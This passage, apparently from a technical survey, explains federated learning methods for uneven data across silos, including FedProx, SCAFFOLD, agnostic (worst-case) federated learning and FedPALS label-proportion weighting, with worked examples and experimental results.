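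If both silos in the example minimise their penalised losses exactly, silo i moves a fraction a_i/(a_i + μ) of the way to its optimum, and the same formula as before gives the point where the model settles.

| μ | FedProx settles at | Gap closed per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.89 | 5% |

FedProx thus reduces drift by slowing local training, much as a smaller step size does, and it cannot reach 0.9 here with any finite μ. According to the general theory in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020), FedProx converges at the same rate as FedAvg even with the best penalty.

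Li and colleagues report that FedProx improved test accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points in a simulation where 90% of the chosen devices were too slow to finish their local training. FedAvg discarded those devices' work and FedProx used it, so FedProx's penalty accounts for only part of the gain. When every device finished, the penalty still made training more stable on data that differed across devices. However, Li and colleagues had tuned the step size for one local pass and then used it for twenty, so a smaller step might also have helped FedAvg.

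### SCAFFOLD

Karimireddy and colleagues' own method, SCAFFOLD, corrects the direction of the local steps. Each silo stores a control variate v_i, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server stores their average v. All of them can start at zero. If every silo takes part, a round goes as follows:

1. The server sends out w and v.
2. Silo i starts from w_i = w and takes K steps of the form w_i ← w_i − η[∇F_i(w_i) − v_i + v].
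3. It computes a new control variate, v_i⁺ = v_i − v + (w − w_i)/(Kη), which equals its average gradient over the K steps.
4. It sends back the changes w_i − w and v_i⁺ − v_i. The server adds the average of the first to w and the average of the second to v.

Subtracting v_i roughly removes the silo's own gradient, and adding v replaces it with the average gradient. At w = 0.9, the gradients in the example are 0.9 at silo 1 and −0.9 at silo 2. With v_1 = 0.9, v_2 = −0.9 and v = 0, the corrected gradient is zero at both silos, so w stays at 0.9 however many local steps they take. Apart from a change of sign, these are the ideal control variates in *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025). The silos start without these values but can learn them. Starting from w = 0 with ten local steps and η = 0.1, SCAFFOLD reaches w = 0.50 after one round, 0.72 after two and 0.88 after five.

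Each of these rounds closes 56% of the gap, hardly more than the 50% that one uncorrected step would close. Long local training helps little here because the two silos' curvatures are so different. For quadratic losses, Karimireddy and colleagues show that the best number of local steps is about β/δ, where β is the largest curvature and δ is the largest difference between a silo's curvature and the average. Here β/δ is 9/4, or about two steps.

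As published, SCAFFOLD doubles the traffic in both directions, because a control variate is as large as the model. If all silos take the same number of steps, they can skip the extra upload, because the server can compute v_i⁺ − v_i as −v − (w_i − w)/(Kη). The server needs only sums over the silos, so secure aggregation still works. But each silo has to keep v_i from round to round, and the estimate goes out of date if the silo rarely takes part.

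On the sorted characters, SCAFFOLD took 77 rounds with one pass per round, compared with 258 for FedAvg. With twenty passes per round, SCAFFOLD took 266 rounds and FedAvg took more than 1,000. FedProx took more than 1,000 rounds in every setting, though its μ was fixed at 1. SCAFFOLD's advantage was much smaller on a two-layer neural network, which reached 80.1% accuracy with SCAFFOLD and 78.7% with FedAvg.

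### Later tests of the two corrections

SCAFFOLD often does no better than FedAvg on deep networks. Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization*. SCAFFOLD corrects local updates using the previous round's gradients in place of current ones, and the possible error grows with the step size, the number of local steps and the curvature of the loss. In deep networks, the curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches a level that depends mainly on the step size. Khandelwal and colleagues found that this level did not fall when they increased the number of local steps, so the correction becomes unreliable when local training is long.

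Their comparison fits this account. On CIFAR-10, where the curvature rose, FedAvg had the lower training loss in all six settings. On handwritten digits, where the curvature fell, SCAFFOLD had the lower loss in all six by a wide margin, for example 0.007 against 0.064. These were small networks trained on at most 1,250 images, and the comparison covers training loss, so it is weak evidence about accuracy on new data. *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity* (2026) reports test accuracies that also fit the account. Going from 10 to 40 local steps raised SCAFFOLD's accuracy from 72% to 89% on evenly divided data but lowered it from 36% to 30% on skewed data.

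Results on language models contradict this pattern. In *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026), SCAFFOLD's advantage over FedAvg in perplexity (lower means better text prediction) grew from 4.5% to 10% as local steps increased from 64 to 256. FedProx did best overall, with perplexity 19% to 34% below FedAvg's, depending on how the text domains were set up.

FedProx also had the best result most often in *Med-MMFL* (2026), a benchmark of medical tasks that combine several kinds of data. It led in 7 of 16 settings, mostly those with uneven silos, but no method won consistently. *FedOAED* (2025) tested methods with few silos available per round, and SCAFFOLD stalled near 20% accuracy on the Shakespeare dataset while FedAvg remained robust. That failure should be less likely among hospitals that can all join every round.

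The penalty lowered performance on robot tasks. In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning...*, Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. It completed 97.5% of simulated tasks with FedAvg and 94.25% with FedProx, a difference of a little over two standard errors. The researchers suggest that the silos' optima were far from the shared model, so the penalty held back useful progress.

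On this evidence, FedProx is worth trying because it adds no communication and setting μ = 0 turns it back into FedAvg. SCAFFOLD is harder to recommend for deep networks unless a trial on similar data shows a gain, but there is a stronger case for using it with logistic models, which many hospitals use.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Most early experiments began with random parameters, whereas organisations today can often start from a model pretrained on other data. *Where to Begin?* (2022), a study from Meta, compared the two starting points on four federated benchmarks. Pretrained models needed less training, reached up to 40% higher accuracy and were less affected by differences between silos.

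In the two-silo example, a better starting value does not change the settling point, because the formula for that point does not include the starting value. The analysis in *Can We Theoretically Quantify the Impacts of Local Updates* (2024) leads to a similar conclusion, that a good start reduces the number of rounds needed but does not remove the error from uneven data. Deep networks have many minima, however, and pretraining may start the model near one that suits all the silos. *Initialization Is Critical* (2026), on forecasting household electricity use, found less drift with pretrained models in most rounds after the first few.

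Even with a pretrained network, uneven silos usually still reduce accuracy. In *FedLWS* (2025), FedAvg with a pretrained network reached 91.3% on CIFAR-10 with mildly uneven silos and 86.7% with strongly uneven ones. *TCT* (2022) also found large gains from pretraining, but uneven data still had an effect. In Zhao and colleagues' one-class test, pretraining raised the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 62%, but the pretrained network was more accurate before federated training than after it.

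Duan and colleagues compared three pretrained robot models on 40 simulated tasks, five at each of eight silos. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Parameters | Robot and video data in pretraining | Pooled training | FedAvg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 3.2 billion | over 10,000 hours | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | thousands of hours | 96.75% | 91.0% |
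| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | about 100 hours | 90.0% | 75.25% |

They attribute the pattern to the amount of pretraining, since a well-pretrained model needs only small updates. But SmolVLA is also about one-seventh the size of the others, and given Jian and Liu's result, size alone could explain some of its deficit.

On physical robots, even π0.5 did much worse with federated training than with pooled training. With two sites, its success rate was 55.0% when federated and 70.8% when pooled; with three, the rates were 43.3% and 67.8%. All sites used the same type of arm, but calibration varied so much that one wrist joint's recorded targets differed by about 102 degrees between two sites. The federated model usually reached the right object but could not grip or place it precisely. Pretraining can therefore remove most of the problem when silos differ only in their tasks, but it did not do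 so when sites recorded the same movement as different joint values.

### The silos' optimum and the target's

A perfect correction for drift only brings w to 0.9, the best value when the two silos are weighted equally. Suppose that 90% of people in the target population resemble those at silo 1 and 10% resemble those at silo 2. The target's loss is then 0.9F_1 + 0.1F_2, which is lowest at w = 0.5.

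| w | How the silos get there | Silos' average loss | Target's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | Drift fully corrected | 0.225 | 0.369 |
| 0.61 | FedAvg, ten local steps | 0.442 | 0.235 |
| 0.50 | FedAvg, unlimited local steps | 0.625 | 0.225 |

Correcting drift makes the model worse for this target, but only by coincidence, because drift depends on the curvatures and the step size, not on the target. If nine in ten people resembled those at silo 2, the best value would be 0.99, and drift would move the model further from it.

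In simulations by Duan and colleagues, federated π0.5 and a model trained on pooled data performed almost equally until the researchers swapped the positions of objects. After the swap, the federated model succeeded in 43% of attempts and the pooled model in 23%. The researchers suggest that averaging removed object positions that individual silos' models had memorised. The pooled model did slightly better with new instructions and changed objects, so averaging does not protect against every kind of shift.

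If the target's mixture is known, the silos can use aggregation weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of one half each. The average loss they minimise is then the target's loss, and a correction such as SCAFFOLD leads to 0.5.

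## Agnostic federated learning: training for the worst mixture of silos

Aggregation weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the right model only if nine in ten people in the target population resemble those at silo 1, and often nobody knows the true proportion. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) propose training for the mixture of silos on which the model does worst.

They assume that the target distribution is T = Σ_i λ_i S_i, where the mixture weights λ_i are non-negative and sum to one but are otherwise unknown. The model minimises the worst-case risk, the largest expected loss over a stated set of possible targets. On the silos' records this is

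min_w max_{λ∈Λ} Σ_i λ_i F_i(w),

where Λ is the set of mixtures considered possible. If Λ contains only the size weights n_i/N, this is FedAvg's objective. If Λ contains every mixture, the maximum is simply the loss at the silo where the model does worst, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. A silo's size then has no effect on the objective.

The target in the earlier hospital example fits this assumption. Young people make up 80% of A's patients and 30% of B's, so a mixture of 40% A and 60% B is half young, like the target, and has the same 12.5% complication rate. A nursing home where 5% of residents count as young doesn't fit, because every mixture of A and B is at least 30% young.

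### The price of caution in a two-silo example

Suppose the model is a single number w and the loss is the squared error. The best value is 0 at silo 1, which holds 90% of the data, and 10 at silo 2, which holds 10%. Weighting the silos by size gives w = 1. Minimizing the worst-case loss makes the two losses equal, w² = (w − 10)², so w = 5.

| | w | Excess loss at silo 1 | Excess loss at silo 2 | Average by size |
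| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size weights | 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Worst case | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A silo's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss that any w could reach there. The worst-case solution cuts the largest excess loss from 81 to 25, but it nearly triples the average loss on the silos' own mixture.

Whether w = 1 or w = 5 is better depends on the target. If a share q of the target population resembles silo 2, the best value is 10q, so w = 5 is closer to it than w = 1 only when q is above 0.3. The full set of mixtures is therefore a poor choice for anyone confident that q is below 0.3. Mohri and colleagues allow a smaller Λ or a prior that favours likely mixtures. If the server knows the target's label proportions, FedPALS can use them directly. The FedPALS tests described below include agnostic federated learning as a baseline.

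### The generalisation bound and skewness

The silos have only finite samples, so a low worst-case loss on their records might be luck. Let L_λ(w) be the expected loss on new cases from mixture λ. Mohri and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model and every mixture in Λ,

L_λ(w) ≤ Σ_i λ_i F_i(w) + 2R(λ) + Mε + M √( s(λ) · log(|Λ_ε|/δ) / (2N) ).

Here M is the largest possible loss, and R(λ) measures how easily the family of models can fit random noise in the weighted records. |Λ_ε| is the number of mixtures needed so that every mixture in Λ is within distance ε of at least one of them. This number can grow exponentially with the number of silos.

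The skewness s(λ) = N Σ_i λ_i²/n_i measures how far the mixture is from the silos' shares of the data. It equals 1 when λ_i = n_i/N, and the last term is then the usual one for N pooled records. N/s(λ) is the effective sample size when silo i's records share the weight λ_i equally. The hospitals hold 10,000 records together, but the effective sample size is about 2,650 for the mixture of 40% A and 60% B, and 1,000 with all the weight on B.

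If every mixture is possible, the size of the smallest silo therefore limits the guarantee. Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping similar clients so that each group has enough records. They also propose subtracting a penalty proportional to s(λ) − 1 inside the maximum, which discourages extreme mixtures.

### Training as a game

The objective describes a game in which one player chooses w to lower the loss and an opponent chooses λ to raise it. If silo i's weight rises slightly, the objective changes in proportion to F_i(w), so the opponent needs only each silo's current loss. One step of the algorithm goes as follows:

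1. The server sends out w, and the silos return estimates of their losses and gradients from samples of their records.
2. The server moves w against the weighted gradient: w ← w − γ_w Σ_i λ_i ∇F_i(w).
3. It adds γ_λ F_i(w) to each λ_i and replaces the result with the nearest set of weights in Λ.

After T steps, the algorithm returns the average of all the values of w. In the example, if w = 1 and λ = (0.9, 0.1), the losses are 1 and 81. A step with γ_λ = 0.001 raises the weights to 0.901 and 0.181. Subtracting 0.041 from each gives 0.86 and 0.14, which sum to one. The best w for these weights is 1.4, so w starts to rise. The game reaches equilibrium at w = 5 with equal weights.

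For convex losses, the expected gap between the model's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Each step requires an exchange with the server. The silos can mask their weighted gradients with secure aggregation, but the server needs each silo's loss separately to update the mixture weights λ.

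### Experiments on income, clothing and text

Mohri and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on the combined data in three tests. In the first, a logistic model predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with 413 people with doctorates in one group and 32,148 others in the other. In the second, a logistic model distinguished three kinds of clothing in small photographs, with one kind per group. In the third, a neural network predicted words in two groups of text, about 50,000 sentences from documents and 300,000 from film dialogue. They measured accuracy, averaged over 50 runs, in the first two tests and perplexity, where lower is better, in the third.

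| | Ordinary training | Worst-case training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income: doctorate | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| Income: no doctorate | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Income: everyone | 82.1% | 80.1% |
| Clothing: shirts | 71.2% | 74.5% |
| Clothing: pullovers | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| Clothing: T-shirts and tops | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Clothing: all | 81.8% | 82.3% |
| Text: documents | 97.0 | 86.3 |
| Text: dialogue | 62.5 | 78.5 |
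| Text: all | 68.2 | 80.0 |

Worst-case training improved results for the worst group in every test. On clothing it also improved the average, but in the other two tests the other group did substantially worse. Among 10,000 people with the same share of doctorates as the census data, it correctly classifies about two more people with doctorates and about 200 fewer people without them. It would be the better choice only for a population in which more than half the people have doctorates. On text, it would be better only if documents made up at least about two thirds of the words.

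### Noisy silos

If the outcomes at silo 2 have random noise with a variance of 36, the best prediction there is still 10, but the loss becomes (w − 10)² + 36. The losses are now equal at w = 6.8, where the excess losses are 46 at silo 1 and 10 at silo 2. The model has moved away from silo 1's best prediction, although neither silo's best prediction has changed. At a variance of 100, the solution reaches 10 and silo 1 has no influence. Weighting silos by size gives w = 1 in all these cases, because the noise only adds a constant to the size-weighted objective.

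This problem is hard to avoid with yes/no outcomes, which are less predictable the closer their rate is to 50%. If hospitals A and B train for the worst mixture with a single predicted complication rate, B has the larger loss at every prediction below 50%. The solution is therefore B's rate of 15.5%, and A's 9,000 patients have no effect on it. The true rate in the target is 12.5%, so this estimate is 3 points too high. Size weighting gave 8.75%, which is 3.75 points too low.

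The same thing happens in the example Mohri and colleagues use to show that ordinary training can fail even with unlimited data. Two silos are the same size, but one always has label 1 and the other's labels are coin tosses. Ordinary training gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, and its worst loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label) is 0.84. Worst-case training gives label 1 a probability of 1/2, and its loss is 0.69 at both silos. No model can have a lower loss than 0.69 on a coin toss, so this solution is perfect for the second silo but makes no use of the first. The worst excess loss is 0.29 for ordinary training and 0.69 for worst-case training.

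*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) describes how one noisy distribution can dominate the maximum, and credits Agarwal and Zhang with the remedy of minimising the largest excess loss. In the two-silo example this gives w = 5 whatever the noise, and for the hospitals it gives 11.75%. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) uses the same idea when noise levels differ between sites. Calculating excess loss requires first estimating the lowest achievable loss at each silo, and a small silo may have too few records for that. DRoL, described below, uses a reward that removes the noise problem.

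### Averaging over the worst fraction of silos

Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues (2021) take a milder approach in *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data*. They minimise the average loss over the worst fraction θ of n silos, which is called the superquantile. This is the same as worst-case training in which no silo's weight may exceed 1/(θn). With θ = 1 all silos count equally, and as θ approaches 0 only the worst one counts.

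With ten hospitals and θ = 0.5, the five with the highest losses each get a weight of 0.2. A noisy hospital would probably always be among the five, but its data alone could no longer determine the result. In the noisy two-silo example, capping each silo's weight at 0.6 (θ = 5/6) gives w = 6 instead of 6.8.

In each round, the silos and the server first estimate a loss threshold that separates the worst fraction of silos from the rest. The silos sort their losses into histograms, add noise for differential privacy and combine the histograms by secure aggregation. Silos whose loss is below the threshold then set their own weight to zero, and the server averages the other silos' models as in FedAvg. The noise hides whether a whole silo took part, and it causes an error in the threshold proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of silos. This error can be negligible with thousands of phones,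 but with ten hospitals it could make the threshold useless.

In tests on images and text, Pillutla and colleagues found that their method had lower error than competing methods at the worst-served clients, especially those with little data, and a similar average error. The server trains a model for each of several values of θ, and each new client chooses the model that works best on its own data, which a target site can't do without outcome data.

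### Reducing the number of rounds

Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, estimate that a direct implementation of Mohri and colleagues' algorithm would need a few hundred thousand rounds, too many for phones. Their method lets clients take many local steps per round and communicate with the server once. The units of the mixture are groups of clients or kinds of data, because a single phone has too few records for a useful guarantee. The server sends out the model and a weight for each group's records. Clients train on the weighted records and return their models with the number of records and the initial loss for each group. The server then multiplies each group's weight by exp(γ_λ × loss) and rescales the weights to sum to one.

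The server needs only totals, so secure aggregation works. The extra traffic is four numbers per group for each client. However, if each hospital is its own group, the group total reveals that hospital's loss.

Ro and colleagues tested the method on posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and on a live Spanish phone keyboard with 1.5 million clients. The table gives perplexity.

| | FedAvg | Agnostic federated averaging |
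| --- | --- | --- |
| Forum: answers | 53.1 | 51.9 |
| Forum: questions | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Keyboard: Argentina | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| Keyboard: other Latin American countries | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| Keyboard: United States | 44.2 | 52.2 |

They emphasise the gains for answers and for Argentina, the hardest groups under FedAvg. But on the keyboard, the highest perplexity, which the method is meant to reduce, rose from 56.0 to 60.6. An exact solution couldn't have a higher worst loss than FedAvg on the training data, so either the training had not reached one or the test data differed from the training data. On the forum, the worst perplexity fell only from 53.1 to 52.7. The method did better on handwriting from high-school students and census workers, where the lower of the two accuracies rose from 82.6% to 84.9%.

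*Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* (Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi, 2021) addresses a different problem with local steps. The mixture weights should respond to the losses at every step, but the server can update them only once per round. In the paper's method, DRFA, the server picks one local step at random and averages the silos' models from that step. It then sends this average to a random set of silos, which return their losses on it. These losses, multiplied by the number of local steps, equal on average the sum over all the steps. Collecting them requires a second exchange in each round.

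For convex losses, Deng and colleagues prove an error bound of order T^(−3/8) for DRFA after T local steps and T^(3/4) rounds. In terms of the number of rounds R, this is R^(−1/2), the same order as for the original algorithm, so the bound does not show that DRFA needs fewer rounds to reach a given accuracy. In an experiment with ten silos that each held one class of clothing, however, DRFA reached 50% accuracy on the worst class in fewer rounds than the original algorithm, while FedAvg had not reached that level after 300 rounds. DRFA's average training accuracy was about as good as FedAvg's.

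Local steps also bring back drift. Sun and Wei (2022), in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning*, show that taking several local steps with a constant step size generally leads to the wrong solution of the game. They add a correction similar to SCAFFOLD's, and the corrected method converges quickly to the right solution. But their proof requires the objective to be strongly convex in w and strongly concave in λ. The plain agnostic objective is linear in λ, so it would need added penalties, such as the one on skewness, to meet this condition.

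Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Learning via Faster Convergence and Compression*, return to one step per round and reset the mixture weights to equal values at regular intervals. Without resets, a weight that had shrunk almost to zero could take very long to recover. For neural networks, their bound on the number of rounds grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of silos, whereas DRFA's grows at least with the square of that number. Going from 10 to 100 silos multiplies the new bound by 4 and the older one by about 100. Both bounds are pessimistic when high accuracy is required, since halving the permitted error multiplies them by at least 256.

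Bai and colleagues counted the rounds needed to reach a set accuracy for the worst writer in a handwriting task. Their method needed about as many rounds as DRFA with 20 and 50 writers, and fewer with 100, 500 and 1,000. Most hospital federations are small enough that this advantage may not matter. The paper's compression method may be more useful to them. With ten silos, sending a random 10% of each gradient's coordinates gave similar accuracy at the worst silo with much less traffic.

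### Targets outside the mixtures

These reductions don't help if the target isn't a mixture of the silos. Training for the worst mixture can then do better or worse than averaging, and the limit of 25 on excess loss may not hold. If the best value in the target is 15, the worst-case solution w = 5 has an excess loss of 100 and the size-weighted solution w = 1 has 196. If the best value is −5, the excess losses are 100 and 36.

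Mohri and colleagues extend their bound to such targets by adding M times the distance from the target to the nearest mixture. For the nursing home, the nearest mixture is hospital B alone, and the distance is |0.05 − 0.30| + |0.95 − 0.70| = 0.5. The bound therefore grows by half of the largest possible loss, which makes it too loose to be useful.

Other methods widen the set of possible targets. In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024), the worst case covers all the sub-populations that could have occurred, including ones that nobody observed. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows each silo's distribution to shift before mixing, up to a limit on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far records would have to move to turn one distribution into another. If every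 outcome in the noise-free two-silo example could be off by up to 2, the solution would still be w = 5, but the guaranteed loss would rise from 25 to 49. A target with a best value of 15 would still be outside the set. Liu and colleagues tested their method only in a simulation of market demand, so how well it works on real silos is unknown.

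## FedPALS: weighting silos by the target's label proportions

Worst-case training ignores any available information about the target site's population. A new clinic may have no patient records yet, but its staff may know from regional statistics that 40% of its pneumonia patients will have a viral infection and 60% a bacterial one. *Overcoming label shift in target-aware federated learning* (Listo Zec, Breitholtz and Johansson, 2026; journal version of a 2024 preprint) presents FedPALS, a method that uses such label proportions to set the aggregation weights.

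### From label proportions to a mixture of silos

FedPALS assumes label shift, so viral pneumonia must produce the same distribution of symptoms and test results at every silo and in the target. It also assumes coverage, meaning that some mixture of the silos has the target's label proportions:

T(Y) = Σ_i α_i S_i(Y),

where the aggregation weights α_i are non-negative and sum to one. Multiplying both sides by the shared P(X|Y) gives T(X,Y) = Σ_i α_i S_i(X,Y). The target's expected loss is then the weighted sum of the silos' expected losses, and the same holds for the gradients. If each silo takes one gradient step and the server averages the results with the weights α_i, the expected outcome is the step that records from the target would have produced. Agnostic federated learning also assumes a mixture but treats its weights as unknown, whereas here the server solves for them.

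The result holds for one local step only, because better weights do not prevent drift.

Coverage often fails. With two labels, the target's share of each label only needs to lie between the lowest and highest shares among the silos. With three labels and two silos, the possible mixtures form a line inside a triangle, and a target will almost never lie exactly on it. A target that lacks a label is also hard to match, because every silo that has the label must get a weight of zero. The server has all the label proportions, so it can check for coverage before training and use the nearest mixture if none matches exactly. In a small simulation with two silos and three labels, Listo Zec and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the target moved away from the nearest mixture but stayed above FedAvg's.

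### Label match against effective sample size

An exact match can put most of the weight on a silo with few records. FedPALS therefore chooses the weights that minimise

Σ_y (T(y) − Σ_i α_i S_i(y))² + λ Σ_i α_i²/n_i.

The first term measures the mismatch in label proportions. The sum in the second term is one divided by the effective sample size. The scalar penalty λ sets how much the effective sample size counts.

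Suppose silo 1 has 9,000 pneumonia records, 80% of them viral, and silo 2 has 1,000 records, 30% of them viral. The target is the clinic with 40% viral cases. FedAvg's weights of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to a population with 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% viral cases. An exact match requires 0.8α + 0.3(1 − α) = 0.4, where α is silo 1's weight, so silo 1 gets 0.2 and silo 2 gets 0.8. The effective sample size is then 1/(0.2²/9,000 + 0.8²/1,000), or about 1,550.

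For other values of λ, the solution is α = (0.2 + 0.002λ)/(1 + λ/450).

| λ | Weight of silo 1 | Weight of silo 2 | Implied viral share | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 40% | 1,552 |
| 150 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 49% | 2,462 |
| 450 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 58% | 4,235 |
| 1,350 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 66% | 7,461 |
| No limit | 0.90 | 0.10 | 75% | 10,000 |

As λ grows, the weights approach FedAvg's weights, n_i/N. As λ approaches zero, the weighted average of the silos' label proportions matches the target's as closely as the silos allow. If several sets of weights match the target exactly, which can happen when there are more silos than labels, FedPALS picks the one with the largest effective sample size.

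The matching weights reduce the effective sample size by 84%, but they still give the better estimate here. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of viral cases and 30% of bacterial ones has an error rate of 22% in the target. Estimating that rate from the silos with FedAvg's weights gives 15% on average, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The matching weights give 22% on average, with a standard error of 1.1 points. If silo 2 had only ten records, the standard error with matching weights would be about 11 points, which is larger than the bias from FedAvg's weights.

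The server can calculate the effective sample size for any λ before training starts. Listo Zec and colleagues use this to pick a few values of λ, such as those that keep 25%, 50% and 75% of the records' effective size. They then train a model for each value and compare the models on validation data.

### Weighting records instead of silos

FedPALS gives every record in a silo the same weight. The silos could instead weight each record by the density ratio for its label. In the example, 75% of the silos' combined cases are viral, so a viral record gets a weight of 0.40/0.75 = 0.53 and a bacterial record gets 0.60/0.25 = 2.4. This also matches the target exactly, and it raises the effective sample size from 1,550 to about 6,050. The increase comes from silo 1's 1,800 bacterial cases, which outnumber silo 2's 700 but get little weight under FedPALS because they share a silo with 7,200 viral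 cases.

Label weights can also match some targets that FedPALS can't. If 90% of the clinic's cases were bacterial, FedPALS with λ = 0 would put all its weight on silo 2, whose bacterial share is only 70%. Label weights would reach 90% with an effective sample size of about 3,070.

Listo Zec and colleagues rule this approach out because the silos would learn the target's label proportions, and a shop may not want competitors to see its sales mix. FedPALS reveals those proportions only to the server, but it also requires each silo to give the server its own label proportions, whereas label weights need only masked totals per label. Hospitals that don't mind disclosing the target's case mix would probably do better with label weights, although Listo Zec and colleagues did not compare the two. Secure aggregation can still hide the model updates in FedPALS if the server tells each silo its weight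 and the silo multiplies its update by that weight before masking.

### Experiments on images

For their test on CIFAR-10, Listo Zec and colleagues simulated nine training silos and one target, each with photographs from three randomly chosen classes. An exact match was possible only if a training silo had the same three classes as the target, which would occur in about 7% of independent random draws. The test therefore mostly shows how well the nearest mixture works. The researchers ran a similar test on pictures of clothing.

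PACS is a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. The FedPALS experiment on PACS used three silos, each missing one class, and cut one of them to a tenth of its size. The target was missing the same class as this small silo, so FedAvg, which weights silos by size, gave the least weight to the silo most like the target.

The table gives accuracy on the target in per cent, with the standard deviation over eight random seeds (three for PACS). The oracle is FedAvg trained on silos that have the target's distribution.

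| | FedPALS | FedAvg | Agnostic federated learning | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, three classes per silo | 65.6 ± 10.1 | 44.0 ± 8.4 | 53.2 ± 0.9 | 85.5 ± 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes per silo | 72.8 ± 17.4 | 46.7 ± 15.8 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 89.2 ± 3.9 |
| Clothing, three classes per silo | 92.4 ± 2.1 | 67.1 ± 22.0 | 78.9 ± 14.7 | 97.6 ± 2.1 |
| Clothing, two classes per silo | 80.6 ± 23.7 | 53.9 ± 36.2 | 78.6 ± 20.0 | 97.5 ± 4.0 |
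| PACS | 86.0 ± 2.9 | 73.4 ± 1.6 | 74.5 ± 0.9 | 90.5 ± 0.3 |

On CIFAR-10 with three classes per silo, FedPALS closed about half the gap between FedAvg and the oracle. On PACS, it closed about three quarters of the gap. When every silo had all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the methods performed about equally well.

The results vary widely between seeds. FedPALS's lead over FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with three classes is more than four standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. But its two-point lead over agnostic federated learning on clothing with two classes is weak evidence, because each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points or more. A real federation has only one set of silos, so its gain could be far from the average.

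For these three datasets, Listo Zec and colleagues chose λ, the other training settings and the stopping point on validation data that resembled the target. Under label shift, a real server could do something similar by collecting each silo's validation loss for each label and weighting these losses by the target's label proportions. If the label shift assumption were wrong, the server could choose the wrong model, and only labelled target records would reveal the mistake. The tuning always selected one pass over the data per round. In separate CIFAR-10 tests with up to 40 passes, FedPALS still did much better than FedAvg.

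### When matching the labels makes the model worse

A closer label match gave better results on PACS but worse results on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which 100 silos represented cameras in different places. The iWildCam score in the table is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

| Effective sample size, as a share of all records | PACS, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
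| --- | --- | --- |
| Closest match (15% for PACS, 8% for iWildCam) | 86.0% | 0.13 |
| 25% | 84.3% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 81.7% | 0.19 |
| 75% | 77.3% | 0.21 |
| 100% (FedAvg) | 73.4% | 0.20 |

On iWildCam, FedPALS was ahead early in training, but the gain faded, and performance plateaued earlier and lower with smaller values of λ. Listo Zec and colleagues point out that label shift may not hold here, because the same species can look different at different locations. They also note that many species have few photographs, so giving some cameras little weight can remove much of what the model could learn about those species. Either problem could produce this pattern. FedProx reached 0.21 alone and 0.23 combined with FedPALS, the best result in the test.

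Wrong label proportions are a smaller worry, at least on PACS. When Listo Zec and colleagues added noise to the target's proportions, accuracy fell from 88.8% at the lowest noise level to 81.4% at the highest, still well above FedAvg. (The 88.8% is higher than the 86.0% without noise, presumably because three seeds are few.)

### Importance weighting with unlabelled inputs

A target site that doesn't know its label proportions can estimate them from unlabelled inputs if label shift holds. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of viral cases and 20% of bacterial cases as viral. If it labels 48% of the target's patients as viral, the true viral share t satisfies 0.9t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.48, so t is 40%. VRLS, the method in *Addressing Label Shift In Distributed Learning Via Entropy Regularization*, uses maximum likelihood to estimate the ratios of test to training label proportions and adds an entropy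 penalty.

Under covariate shift, the silos need density ratios for the inputs. In *Federated Learning under Covariate Shifts with Generalization Guarantees*, Ramezani-Kebrya, Liu and colleagues (2023) consider sites that each have a training population and a different test population. Their method, FTW-ERM, minimises the average loss over all the test populations. Site k multiplies the loss on each training record by Σ_l q_l(x)/p_k(x), where p_k(x) is the distribution of inputs in site k's training data and q_l(x) is the distribution in site l's test population.

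To estimate this ratio, the sites send unlabelled test inputs to the server, which shuffles them and sends them to every site. Shuffling hides which site a record came from but leaves the record readable, so hospitals would be sharing raw patient data with only the outcome removed. A second version, FITW-ERM, shares no data because each site estimates only q_k(x)/p_k(x) from its own records. It corrects for the difference between a site's own training and test populations but not for the other sites' test populations.

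| Accuracy, averaged over sites | FTW-ERM | FITW-ERM | FedAvg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing, 5 sites | 82.5% | 79.4% | 54.8% |
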